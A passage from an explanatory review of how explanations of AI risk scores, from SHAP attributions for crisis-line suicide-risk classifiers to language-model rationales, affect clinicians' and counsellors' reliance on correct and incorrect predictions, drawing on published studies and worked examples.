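Munz and colleagues report that the combined ranking did better than the methods they compared it with on sufficiency, completeness and predictive power. Researchers usually measure sufficiency by giving the model only the highlighted messages, and completeness by giving it everything else. If f is the model's risk score, x is the whole chat and r is the set of highlighted messages, the two calculations are

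$$\text{sufficiency gap} = f(x) - f(r)$$

$$\text{completeness} = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } r)$$

A good explanation has a small sufficiency gap and a large completeness value. Suppose a chat scores 0.90, the highlighted messages alone score 0.85, and the chat without them scores 0.30. The sufficiency gap is 0.05, so the highlighted messages are nearly enough to produce the score. Removing them lowers the score by 0.60, which is the completeness value, so they also contain most of what the model relied on.

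An explanation can pass one test and fail the other. If a texter mentions a plan twice and the system highlights only one of the messages, that message alone may still score 0.85. But the score for the rest of the chat may be 0.88, because the other mention is still there. A counsellor with little time might be satisfied with one clear message, while a developer who wants to find everything the model relies on needs the second one too. (Completeness in the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is a different property, which concerns the sum of the shares.)

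Both measures test faithfulness, so they only show which messages the model responded to. A false flag can therefore have an explanation that is both sufficient and complete. The measures also share the problem of artificial inputs, since a chat with its most important messages removed may be unlike anything in the training data.

### From messages to clinical risk factors

Next, a system built on Meta's language model Llama-3.1 links the chats to the Suicide Risk Factors lexicon. *SAGE* (2026) describes the lexicon as more than 4,000 phrases in 20 categories, which draw on clinical instruments such as the Patient Health Questionnaire for depression and the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale for suicidal behaviour. "Nobody would miss me", for example, might fall under thwarted belongingness, the clinical term for feeling that one doesn't belong.

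Munz and colleagues compared the system's categories with the experts' categories, using two measures of overlap. Suppose the experts choose hopelessness, loneliness and a past attempt, and the system chooses hopelessness, a past attempt and self-harm. They agree on two of the four categories named, so intersection over union is 0.50. The F1 score, which averages the share of the system's choices that match the experts' and the share of the experts' choices that the system found, is 0.67. The Llama layer improved both measures.

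This shows that the system interprets messages more like an expert does, but not that the risk model responded to a message for the same reason. The word "miss" may have raised the score because it is common in goodbye messages, while the counsellor sees "thwarted belongingness". The highlighted message helps explain the score. If the screen also shows the category, which helps explain why the person might be in danger, the counsellor can at least check whether it fits the message.

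Hotline counsellors who tried the system rated the explanations as more helpful and easier to understand when they included the categories, with no increase in mental effort. The child welfare screeners in the study by Zytek and colleagues also wanted inputs they could understand. Categories may also help the counsellor decide what to ask next. But clinical language could also make a false flag more convincing, and helpfulness ratings don't measure whether it does.

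### Words that SHAP highlighted in German chats

A counsellor learns less from highlighted single words. *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction in Youth Crisis Text Line Users* (Thomas, 2025) describes a classifier developed from 1,348 chats with krisenchat, a German text line for young people. Three trained raters sorted the chats into three groups: not suicidal, suicidal ideation, and advanced suicidal engagement. The last group covers people who are considering a method, have set a date, are making preparations or have attempted suicide.

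SHAP linked suicidal ideation to self-reference, negation, low self-esteem, a focus on problems and expressions of isolation. Chats with advanced engagement had similar features, along with absolutist language and frequent references to lethal methods and injuries. A counsellor would want to notice a reference to a method, but words such as "I" and "not" appear in nearly every helpline conversation, so highlighting them gives the counsellor nothing to follow up. Thomas also cautions that a word's effect in this type of model depends on its context, which limits how far these general patterns apply to an individual chat.

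For privacy reasons, Thomas illustrates the explanations with an invented chat in which a user misspells the German phrase for "broke up". The model gave the misspelled phrase little importance, which Thomas takes as evidence that it handles typing errors well. The low importance could equally mean that the model failed to recognise the break-up, and Thomas acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that the model does not fully capture misspelled language. Rerunning the chat with the spelling corrected would help to settle the question.

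The scores that would appear beside the highlighted words also need improvement. The classifier found 72% of the cases of advanced engagement and was right 69% of the time when it applied that label, but Thomas had balanced the three groups in the test data by repeating examples from the rarer ones. Advanced engagement would be much rarer in a live queue, so a larger share of the flags would be false. The predicted probabilities were also unreliable enough that Thomas recommends recalibrating the model before anyone uses it.

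### Why bullying seemed to lower the risk

The lexicon Munz and colleagues use comes from earlier work on Sahar, an Israeli helpline where trained volunteers answer anonymous chats. Grimland, Benatov and colleagues analysed about 17,600 chats from 2017 to 2021 in *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning with psychological factors* (2024). Volunteers had labelled 3,097 of the chats as containing suicidal thoughts. Several researchers worked on both projects, so the two are not independent.

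Grimland and colleagues trained a language model called SR-BERT to predict the volunteers' labels, and built the lexicon into its training. They then used logistic regression to relate the lexicon's categories to the labels and find out which risk factors mattered. The regression explains the volunteers' labels rather than SR-BERT's predictions, although they describe it as opening the model's black box. It shows what kind of language is more common in suicidal chats, but SR-BERT may have relied on something else.

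Hopelessness had the strongest association, with an odds ratio of 2.08. For a chat with the average risk of 17.6%, multiplying the odds by 2.08 would raise the risk to about 31%. The odds ratios were 1.72 for a history of suicide attempts, 1.45 for self-harm and 1.35 for thwarted belongingness. Depressive symptoms had hardly any association (1.06), and loneliness had no clear one.

The surprising results were for bullying (0.81) and for identifying as LGBTQ (0.79), both of which went with a lower risk. This does not mean that either protects anyone. The regression compares people who contacted a helpline with one another, and those who are not suicidal must have had some other reason to get in touch. Bullying is one such reason. The invented figures below show how this can reverse an association:

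| | Bullied | Not bullied |
|---|---|---|
| Young people | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Those with suicidal thoughts | 100 (10%) | 450 (5%) |
| Of these, contact the helpline (20%) | 20 | 90 |
| Others who contact the helpline (10% of bullied, 2% of not bullied) | 90 | 171 |
| Share of chats with suicidal thoughts | 18% | 34% |

Bullying doubles the rate of suicidal thoughts among these young people. But on the helpline, a chat from someone who has been bullied is only about half as likely to involve suicidal thoughts as a chat from someone who hasn't. If the counsellor's screen listed bullying as a factor that lowered the score, it could describe the model accurately, but the counsellor might still take it as a reason to worry less about a bullied child. The screen would at least have to state that the comparison is with other people who contact the helpline.

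### Different explanations from the same chats

In *Explainable AI for suicide risk detection*, Grimland, Liberman and colleagues (2025) divided the Sahar chats by gender and age. Previous attempts and hopelessness were among the strongest predictors in every group. Loneliness predicted suicidal thoughts among women but not men, and thwarted belongingness had a higher odds ratio among men (1.12) than among women (1.06). The researchers did not test whether these gender differences were larger than chance would produce, and the confidence intervals for thwarted belongingness overlap considerably. An operator would need better evidence before showing counsellors different risk factors for men and women.

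The two analyses also differ on timing. In the 2024 paper, the odds ratio for hopelessness was 2.73 after the first fifth of a chat and 2.08 for the whole chat. In the 2025 paper, most associations grew stronger as the chat went on. Both analyses use essentially the same conversations, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers built their regressions. A counsellor who receives a flag a few minutes into a chat could therefore be told that hopelessness matters more or less, depending on which regression the developer chose.

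The 2025 paper also tests logistic regression as a prediction model. The model counts phrases from the lexicon, and anyone can see how much each category contributes without SHAP. However, the loss of accuracy is much larger than the one Räz found with employment records. Its AUC was 0.847, compared with 0.921 for SR-BERT, and it detected 48.4% of the suicidal chats, compared with 78.3% for SR-BERT.

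| For every 1,000 chats, 176 of them suicidal | Readable model | SR-BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal chats flagged | 85 | 138 |
| Suicidal chats missed | 91 | 38 |
| False flags | 32 | 62 |

The comparison is rough because the two papers may not have used the same test chats, and lowering the readable model's threshold would make it catch more. Still, SR-BERT would find 53 more suicidal chats and raise 30 more false flags, which most crisis lines would surely accept. Conversations are harder than administrative records for a readable model because people can express the same idea in many ways, and the lexicon matches only phrases that its creators anticipated.

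### Testing counsellors' decisions

The reported results from these crisis-line projects do not compare counsellors' triage decisions with and without explanations, and possibly no published study does. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* comes a little closer. The researchers had GPT write reasons for a hotline model's predictions, then asked experts to evaluate the reasons for both correct and incorrect predictions. This can show whether wrong predictions come with convincing reasons, but rating an explanation is a different task from deciding which caller needs help first.

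A crisis line could run the missing study with past chats that experts have already classified. Counsellors would judge each chat, see the flag with or without an explanation, and judge the chat again. If explanations reduced over-reliance from 70% to 50%, detecting the difference with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level would take about 93 judgements of false flags in each group. Forty counsellors, half of them with explanations, could provide 100 per group if each judged 15 flagged chats, five of them falsely flagged. The study would need to be somewhat larger because judgements by the same counsellor tend to be similar, but it would still be far smaller than the Colorado trial.

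The choice of participants would also matter. Sahar's volunteers label a chat as suicidal when the person explicitly says they are thinking of ending their life, which a volunteer reading the messages will usually notice without a flag. Each shift's supervisor, who may have to choose which of several conversations to look at, has more to gain from a flag with one or two well-chosen messages beside it.

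### Pop-ups and passive alerts

How a flag appears on screen can change what clinicians do. Researchers at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee linked a model that predicts suicide attempts within 30 days to an alert in clinicians' software. *Implementation barriers to suicide prevention-focused clinical decision support* (Walsh, 2023) describes a pilot in the university's neurology clinics. Walsh and others argue that alerts could be especially valuable where suicide prevention is not a routine part of care.

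*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, a 2025 randomised trial by Walsh and colleagues, compared a pop-up alert that interrupted the clinician with a passive alert that did not. In 596 encounters with 561 participants, the pop-up led to significantly more in-person assessments of suicide risk. Clinicians also assessed more patients with the pop-up than they had in the previous year, although that comparison is weaker because other things may have changed since then.

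The trial's main result is about whether clinicians acted on the flags, not whether the flags were right or whether fewer patients went on to attempt suicide. The researchers call for larger trials that measure suicidal thoughts and behaviour and take account of how many alerts clinicians can handle. A pop-up probably makes clinicians respond more often to true and false flags alike, much like the persuasive explanation in the invented example of 10,000 conversations. That can be worthwhile here because the response is an assessment, in which the clinician learns more about the patient before deciding what to do. But the benefit would shrink if clinicians saw so many pop-ups that they began closing them unread, as Brown feared they would with an oversensitive algorithm.

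Researchers who test explanations need to deliver flags the same way to both groups. If one group of clinicians sees reasons in a pop-up and the other sees a bare score at the side of the screen, the first group may act more often simply because the pop-up interrupted them.

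## Clinicians shown explanations of wrong predictions

An experiment must include some wrong predictions to show whether explanations help clinicians. When every prediction is right, anything that makes clinicians agree with the model also makes them more accurate, so a persuasive explanation looks as good as one that helps them tell right predictions from wrong ones. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports better accuracy with explained advice, but all the advice it tested was correct. The researchers acknowledge that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications.

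Simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose a reviewer makes yes-or-no decisions, a share p of the predictions is right, and the reviewer accepts a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)(1-b)$$

If an explanation raises both a and b by 20 percentage points, accuracy changes by 20 × (2p − 1) points. It rises by 20 points if every prediction is right and by about 7 points if two-thirds are. In the invented example of 10,000 conversations, where only 14% of the flags are right, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 14 points. The experimenter chooses p, and that choice can make an explanation look good or bad when a study reports only overall accuracy. A useful study reports results separately for right and wrong predictions.

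### Choosing antidepressants with correct and incorrect advice

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues studied this with 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them in psychiatry. Each clinician read 17 short descriptions of patients with depression and chose a drug for each patient. Five descriptions came without advice. The other 12 each came with a recommendation that the researchers had written to look like a model's output, and four of these recommendations were incorrect. The researchers told clinicians that each recommendation came from a different model, to keep them from forming a view of any one model's reliability.

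Five experienced psychopharmacologists had rated each of 24 antidepressants for every patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). A clinician's accuracy score was the most common expert rating of the drug the clinician picked. Correct recommendations were drugs the experts rated 1, and incorrect ones were drugs the experts rated 0, such as venlafaxine for a patient with a history of hypertensive heart disease.

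Clinicians saw each recommendation with one of four kinds of explanation:

- no explanation
- a placebo, which stated only that recommendations were based on patients' diagnosis codes
- a list of four features of the patient's history that had contributed to the prediction
- prescribing rules relevant to the patient, for example that sedating drugs suit people with insomnia

The placebo was meant to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing any explanation. Without a recommendation, clinicians scored 0.357 on average (95% interval 0.333 to 0.381). The table gives their scores with a recommendation.

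| Explanation | Correct recommendation | Incorrect recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 (0.355–0.433) | 0.298 (0.250–0.345) |
| Placebo | 0.357 (0.318–0.397) | 0.311 (0.262–0.359) |
| List of features | 0.397 (0.356–0.437) | 0.262 (0.214–0.310) |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 (0.352–0.428) | 0.327 (0.277–0.376) |
| All four together | 0.384 (0.365–0.403) | 0.299 (0.275–0.322) |

Incorrect recommendations clearly lowered clinicians' scores. Correct ones may have raised them slightly, but the improvement over no advice was not statistically significant. With correct and incorrect recommendations combined, clinicians scored 0.356, almost the same as without advice, whereas always copying the recommendation would have scored 0.667.

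When recommendations were incorrect, the list of features was the only explanation with which clinicians scored significantly lower than they did without advice (0.262 against 0.357). Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because that drop combines the effect of the wrong advice with the effect of the list. Clinicians given the same wrong advice with no explanation scored 0.298, which is only 0.036 higher than with the list. The standard error of that difference is roughly 0.034 if we treat the answers as independent, so it could easily be chance. The safer conclusion is that listing features did not protect clinicians from bad advice.

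Clinicians' own ratings would not have revealed any of this. Their confidence was about 3.6 or 3.7 out of 5 whether the advice was correct, incorrect or absent. They rated incorrect recommendations slightly less helpful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52), but the type of explanation did not significantly affect these helpfulness ratings.

Some participants may also have answered carelessly. Clinicians who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning, about a fifth of the sample, chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, close to the 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs. Greater familiarity also went with lower accuracy, higher confidence and higher ratings of the advice. Jacobs and colleagues interpret this as a sign that experience with machine learning affects willingness to use it. But they recruited online over two days and paid with gift cards, and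 people clicking through without reading could produce the same pattern. Careless answers would shrink every difference in the table, including any real benefit of explanations.

### Diagnoses from a biased model

The second experiment had more participants and used explanations that should have exposed the errors. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each saw descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

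Clinicians reviewed the first two patients without a model's prediction, to establish a baseline. They reviewed the next six with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a systematically biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The explanations were images that marked the parts of the X-ray that influenced each prediction.

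| Prediction | Explanation | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Baseline | 73.0% (68.3–77.8) |
| Standard model | No | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | 75.9% |
| Standard model | Yes | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 77.4% |
| Biased model | No | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | 61.7% |
| Biased model | Yes | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) | 63.9% |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased predictions (interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have had no effect, made things slightly worse, or recovered up to about two-thirds of the loss. A full recovery is very unlikely. With the standard model, explanations were associated with an extra 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that this could also be due to chance.

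According to The Hospitalist, when clinicians saw biased predictions without explanations, most of their loss in accuracy was in specificity, meaning they more often diagnosed conditions the patient did not have. Explanations did little to prevent this error, which is the same kind as accepting a false flag.

The result is striking because the researchers had deliberately made the faults obvious. For the biased predictions, the explanations marked parts of the X-ray unrelated to the illness. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of low bone density in patients over 80, which presumably indicated the patient's age to the model. A clinician who noticed this and ignored the prediction should have done about as well as at baseline.

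To benefit from the explanation, though, a clinician had to look at the marked area, know that it showed what the prediction depended on, realise that bones were the wrong evidence for pneumonia, and set aside a diagnosis they had already seen. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, stressed that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The experiment does not show at which step they went wrong. Training could help if they did not know how to read the images, but it would help much less if they never looked at them.

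The study was an online survey, so clinicians could not examine the patient or order another test. They all saw the patients without predictions first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparisons with baseline. The comparison between clinicians with and without explanations doesn't have this problem, because the researchers randomly assigned who saw explanations.

### An explained score that improved prediction

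Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who introduced SHAP, also worked on an encouraging experiment with explained risk scores. In *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* (2017), Lundberg, Nair and colleagues built a system called Prescience from the records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. It predicts whether a patient's blood oxygen saturation will fall too low, to 92% or less, and shows which factors raised or lowered the risk.

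In one example, the patient's odds were 2.4 times the typical odds. The display broke this down into a factor of 0.75 for a normal pulse, 1.4 for a low volume of air per breath, 1.9 for a high body mass index and 1.2 for everything else. The four factors multiply to give 2.4 for the same reason that SHAP shares in log-odds add up.

Five practising anaesthesiologists watched replayed data from past operations and estimated the risk, either for the whole operation before it began (198 tasks) or for the next five minutes (523 tasks). Lundberg and colleagues split the tasks into two halves and gave each doctor help from Prescience with one half. No doctor judged the same task twice.

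| Prediction | Doctors alone | Doctors with Prescience | Prescience alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole operation (AUC) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Next five minutes (AUC) | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Unlike the strep throat study, this experiment used a real model with real errors, so the improvement was not built into the design. But it cannot show whether the explanation helped, because the assisted doctors saw both the score and the factors, and the unassisted doctors saw neither. When doctors departed from the score, they were more likely to be wrong than right. A doctor who only copied the score would have had an AUC of 0.83 or 0.81, better than the assisted doctors achieved, so the score alone could account for the entire gain.

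The small p-values (below 0.0001 for both kinds of task) are also weaker evidence than they seem. Lundberg and colleagues calculated them by resampling the tasks, which accounts for chance in which patients were chosen but not in which five doctors took part. They had also selected tasks so that oxygen fell too low in about half of the operations and a third of the five-minute periods. Low oxygen is rarer in practice, so real alarms would be false much more often.

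The explanation could still help with treatment. If the risk has risen because the patient is taking in less air with each breath, the anaesthesiologist can act on that. About 20% of the predicted risk came from drugs and settings under the doctor's control. Lundberg and colleagues tested only whether doctors could predict low oxygen, not whether they prevented it.

An experiment with 35 neurosurgeons provides the missing comparison, though for a different task. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that the surgeons read 25 brain scans without help, then with a prediction, and then with a prediction plus an image marking the pixels that influenced it. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the explanation, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons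 went through the three conditions in that order, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the scans again, which would make the explanation's contribution look larger than it was.

### What reviews of many experiments find

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the broadest synthesis, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments and reached a similar result. On average, people with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Teams tended to beat both when the person alone was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Adding explanations did not significantly change how teams compared with the better of the two.

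If explanations generally produced a large benefit, it should have appeared in a sample of this size. But an average near zero does not prove that explanations have no effect. Most of the evidence compares experiments that used explanations with others that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and models. The average could also combine benefits in some tasks with harm in others.

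Newer reviews show that little of the research can settle the matter. The 2026 review of medical imaging rated only eight of the studies it assessed (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of the eight surveyed 97 clinicians and found high ratings for understandability and trust, but did not measure whether their decisions improved. Another randomly assigned 118 participants, none of them experts, to one of three types of explanation. Understanding, trust and satisfaction were highest among those who saw counterfactuals, which show how an image would have to change for the prediction to change. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* (Wang, Song and Wang, 2026) found that SHAP had become the dominant method but that the field had no standard framework for evaluating explanations.

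Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise two 2026 meta-analyses of clinicians assisted by language models. Assisted clinicians did better than unassisted ones on several measures of diagnosis, but the size of the benefit varied between models, study designs and types of case, and there was a substantial risk of bias. The meta-analyses measured the value of the advice, so we can't infer from them whether explaining the advice helps.

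### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

The best account of these results starts from the reviewer's effort. A reviewer can accept a prediction with almost no effort or redo the whole task, which may take a long time. An explanation helps when it gives the reviewer a check that is quicker than redoing the task and good at exposing wrong answers.

Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with mazes in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Finding the way out of a large maze is slow, but anyone can follow a suggested path and see whether it goes through a wall. In five experiments with 731 participants, people's over-reliance depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use, and how much money they could earn by being right. Explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, where they saved a lot of work, but not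 in easy ones, which people could solve themselves about as quickly.

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the prediction, and that most explanations in the experiments it examined did not allow this. A list of influential inputs, for example, may be perfectly faithful to the model and still leave the reviewer to do the entire task.

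This fits the neurosurgeons, who had to read the scan anyway to find out whether the marked pixels showed a tumour or anything else important. It also fits the pattern in the antidepressant study. The listed features were already in the patient's description, and knowing that they had influenced the model did not help clinicians check the drug. A prescribing rule is easier to use because a clinician can compare a contraindication with the patient's history in a few seconds. Clinicians given incorrect advice scored higher with the rules than with the features (0.327 against 0.262), although the difference could be due to chance.

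Expertise also affects how easily people can check a prediction. A dermatologist can compare a diagnosis with the picture almost at once, but a layperson may have no way to check it. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a study of skin disease in which non-experts deferred to a language model's wrong diagnoses while clinicians caught errors. Explanations also affected the two groups differently. This is another reason not to assume that results from online volunteers apply to trained reviewers.

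The X-ray experiment is harder to reconcile with the account. A clinician should be able to see that a model has relied on bones much faster than they could make a fresh diagnosis, yet the explanations had no clear effect. The account could still be right if the explanation images were unfamiliar and therefore hard to interpret, or if they discredited the model's evidence without showing the right diagnosis. But if researchers estimate how much effort an explanation takes to use only after seeing whether it worked, they can make the account fit any result. They should instead measure how long people take to catch a wrong prediction with the explanation and how long they take to do the task without it, then use those times to predict which explanations will reduce over-reliance.

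### Checking a prediction about the future

A risk flag is much harder to check than a path through a maze. The person deciding whether to investigate a family cannot look up whether the agency will remove the child within two years, and an employment counsellor cannot look up who will be out of work in twelve months. Reviewers who redo the task only make a second prediction, which doesn't show whether the flag is right.

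It may be unclear what would count as a wrong prediction in a single case. About half of the children with Colorado's top score stay at home, so the model has not necessarily made a mistake when one of them does. In the antidepressant experiment, the researchers could label a recommendation incorrect before anyone saw it, but people who review risk scores have no such answer to check a score against.

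A reviewer can still check whether the facts behind the score are right. If an explanation lists "no past referrals", a screener can check this against the file, as in the Allegheny example. If it highlights "I've written the letters", a counsellor can read the surrounding messages and see that the texter meant job applications. Both checks are quicker than reading a whole file or a long chat because the explanation shows the reviewer where to look for the model's error.

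Checking the facts in an explanation removes only the false flags that come from false or misread facts. In the invented example, the reviewer receives 160 true flags and 980 false ones. Suppose 15% of the false ones come from such errors, and the explanation lets the reviewer catch all of them without rejecting any true flags. That removes 147 false flags and leaves 833, so the share of flags that are right rises from 14% to 16%. The remaining false flags are for people who did say or do what the explanation lists but did not have the predicted outcome.

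Crisis lines have an advantage because some of what counsellors need to know is already true or false when the flag arrives. A highlighted message can prompt the counsellor to ask the texter about a plan. An employment counsellor can ask about motivation or childcare, but the answers cannot establish whether an employer will hire the person next spring. The account therefore gives no reason to expect a list of SHAP factors to make employment counsellors more accurate. It does not explain why they became less accurate, which probably has more to do with how they interpreted the factors.

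### Deciding before seeing the advice

If reviewers can't easily check a prediction, a system can instead prompt them to think about the case before the prediction can influence them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this online with 199 people, who chose which ingredients to replace in meals to reduce the carbohydrates. In one design, participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and explanation, and could then change their choice. In another, they had to wait for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click to see it.

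Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The benefit also went mainly to people who scored high on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. An operator could not count on it for every reviewer, or at the end of a long shift. Because the main analysis pooled the three designs, it is stronger evidence for interrupting people in general than for having them decide first.

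Clinicians may benefit from AI advice without deciding first. Bokov and colleagues describe a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came as a first or second opinion. Neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone. However, the advice was good on the whole, and a design that protects people from bad advice helps most when bad advice is common.

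To calculate relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, researchers also need to know what clinicians decided before they saw the AI's advice. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), general practitioners diagnosed ten skin lesions, saw an AI diagnosis that might be wrong, and then decided whether to change their answer. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), 50 doctors planned a patient's care and then revised their plans with AI help. The second study randomised whether the patient was a white man or a Black woman, but not whether doctors received AI help, so it cannot fully separate the effect of the advice from the effect of thinking about the case twice. Adding a control group that reconsiders the case without advice would solve this.

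If deciding first adds three minutes to each of the 1,140 flags in the invented example, reviewers need another 57 hours, and people at risk wait longer. Deciding first may also increase under-reliance, because people who have committed to an answer can be reluctant to abandon it. Screeners who trust the score mainly when it agrees with them, as many in Colorado did, might dismiss it even more readily after writing down their own decision.

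Risk flags create a practical problem that the experiments did not have. If the software sends reviewers only flagged cases, they know what the model predicted as soon as a case arrives, so hiding the score doesn't make their first judgement independent. To make it independent, the operator would have to mix in unflagged cases and conceal which were which. Reviewers would have more work for the same number of flags, although they might also find some of the people the model had missed. Child welfare hotlines can avoid the extra work because screeners assess every report, whatever its score.

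## Written rationales and citations from language models

Most of the explanations in these experiments were lists, rules or marked images. A language model can also explain a flag in sentences and attach passages meant to support the explanation. How much a reviewer should trust such a rationale depends partly on how the model produced it.

### Three ways to produce a rationale

Suppose somebody texts a helpline: "I gave my pills to my sister last night because I didn't trust myself. Today is a bit better." The software flags the message as high risk. A counsellor would probably want to talk to this person anyway, but the reason shown beside the flag could affect how urgently they reply and what they ask first.

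One way to produce that reason starts with a feature attribution. A classifier scores the message, SHAP divides the score among the words, and a second model turns the shares into sentences. Suppose "pills" gets 0.30, "didn't trust myself" gets 0.20 and "a bit better" gets −0.10. The second model writes, "The texter has pills and doesn't trust themselves with them." The share for "pills" shows only that the word raised the score. The second model adds the false claim that the texter still has the pills and leaves out "a bit better", which lowered the score. Even if the second model described the shares accurately, its sentences would repeat any errors in them.

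A language model can also make the prediction itself, and the operator can then ask it why. It might write, "The texter is giving away possessions, a recognised warning sign." Giving away possessions can be a warning sign, but handing pills to a relative is a precaution. The model writes this after it has already answered "high risk", so the explanation may only justify that answer, and the word "pills" alone could have produced the flag.

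The model can also reason in writing before it answers. If it misreads the precaution as a warning sign in this reasoning, the mistake can cause the flag, and a counsellor who spots it has good reason to doubt the flag. But this works only if the written steps determine the answer, and they may not. The model could correctly note that the texter no longer has the pills and feels better, and still answer "high risk".

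In all three cases the counsellor can catch a false statement about the texter by comparing the rationale with the message, but cannot tell from the message whether the rationale is right about what raised the score.

### Turning SHAP values into sentences

In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Enhance Machine Learning Interpretability and Predictive Performance*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2025) present a model that estimates whether a mental health patient will return to the emergency department within 30 days. They developed it from 42,464 visits by 27,904 patients at one academic hospital in the southern United States. To explain a prediction, a language model receives the attribution scores (SHAP values), the patient's details and statistics about the other patients, and writes a short narrative that connects this information to medical knowledge.

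Two experts checked 100 randomly chosen narratives against the records, the reference material and the SHAP values. They found one error, a figure of 92 that should have been 93. This is a good result, but even with no serious errors in a sample of 100, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%.

The researchers describe this as 99% accuracy, but the figure measures the accuracy of the narratives, not the predictions. The best version of the prediction model found only 34% of the patients who returned, and 28% of the patients it flagged did not return. A narrative about one of those false flags could match the SHAP values perfectly and pass every check. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess whether the narratives affected clinicians' decisions or trust. The added medical knowledge could also make an association in the hospital's records sound like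 a cause of the patient's return.

In the CLPsych 2024 shared task, teams competed at using language models to find evidence for the suicide risk levels that experts had assigned to Reddit users. Preiss and Chen (2024) describe their entry in *Incorporating Word Count Information into Depression Risk Summary Generation*. They trained a classifier on users' posts and used SHAP to extract the phrases that pointed towards the highest risk level. They kept the longest phrases, up to a limit, and had Mistral-7B summarise them under five headings, including emotions and social support.

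The system produced summaries for 125 users. It scored 0.85 for recall and 0.93 for consistency on the competition's automatic measures. Preiss and Chen also read the summaries and judged 78% of them to be good, half of these in full sentences and half as lists. Only one summary was nonsensical. They also checked 136 of the extracted phrases and found 88% acceptable, while 6% seemed unrelated to suicide risk.

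The classifier, however, was right only 51% of the time on a test with four equally common risk levels, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The summaries could be much better than the classifier because the phrases came from posts on a forum for people with suicidal thoughts, and almost any long extract from such posts will contain something relevant. A good summary is therefore little evidence that the classifier relied on the right things.

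The method also looks only for evidence of high risk. SHAP selects phrases that point towards it, and Mistral is instructed to find signs of depressed or suicidal thoughts. The summary could include "didn't trust myself" from the invented message, but probably not "a bit better". Employment counsellors had the same problem when a high rating came with six factors that all raised the risk.

Preiss and Chen did not test the summaries on reviewers. They also left for later work a comparison with summaries that a language model writes directly from the posts. If those were just as good, SHAP would add little to the description of the person, though it might still help explain the classifier.

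Readers tend to like explanations of this kind. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, which describes a similar system for heart rhythms, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that the reports increased their trust. But part of the appeal may be that people prefer text to charts. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method among members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted the other method more, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the explanation was text or a chart.

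### Doctors' agreement with explained diagnoses

A rationale can also change what reviewers accept. In *Deciphering Diagnoses*, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (2023) showed three experienced doctors 500 sets of patients' complaints, each with a diagnosis and an explanation by GPT-3.5. The doctors judged whether each diagnosis was a valid hypothesis, and later judged mostly the same cases again without the explanations.

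All three doctors agreed with more diagnoses when they had the explanation. The first accepted 38 diagnoses only with the explanation and 11 only without it. The second accepted 39 and 17, and the third 48 and 7. The net increase was roughly 5 to 9 percentage points.

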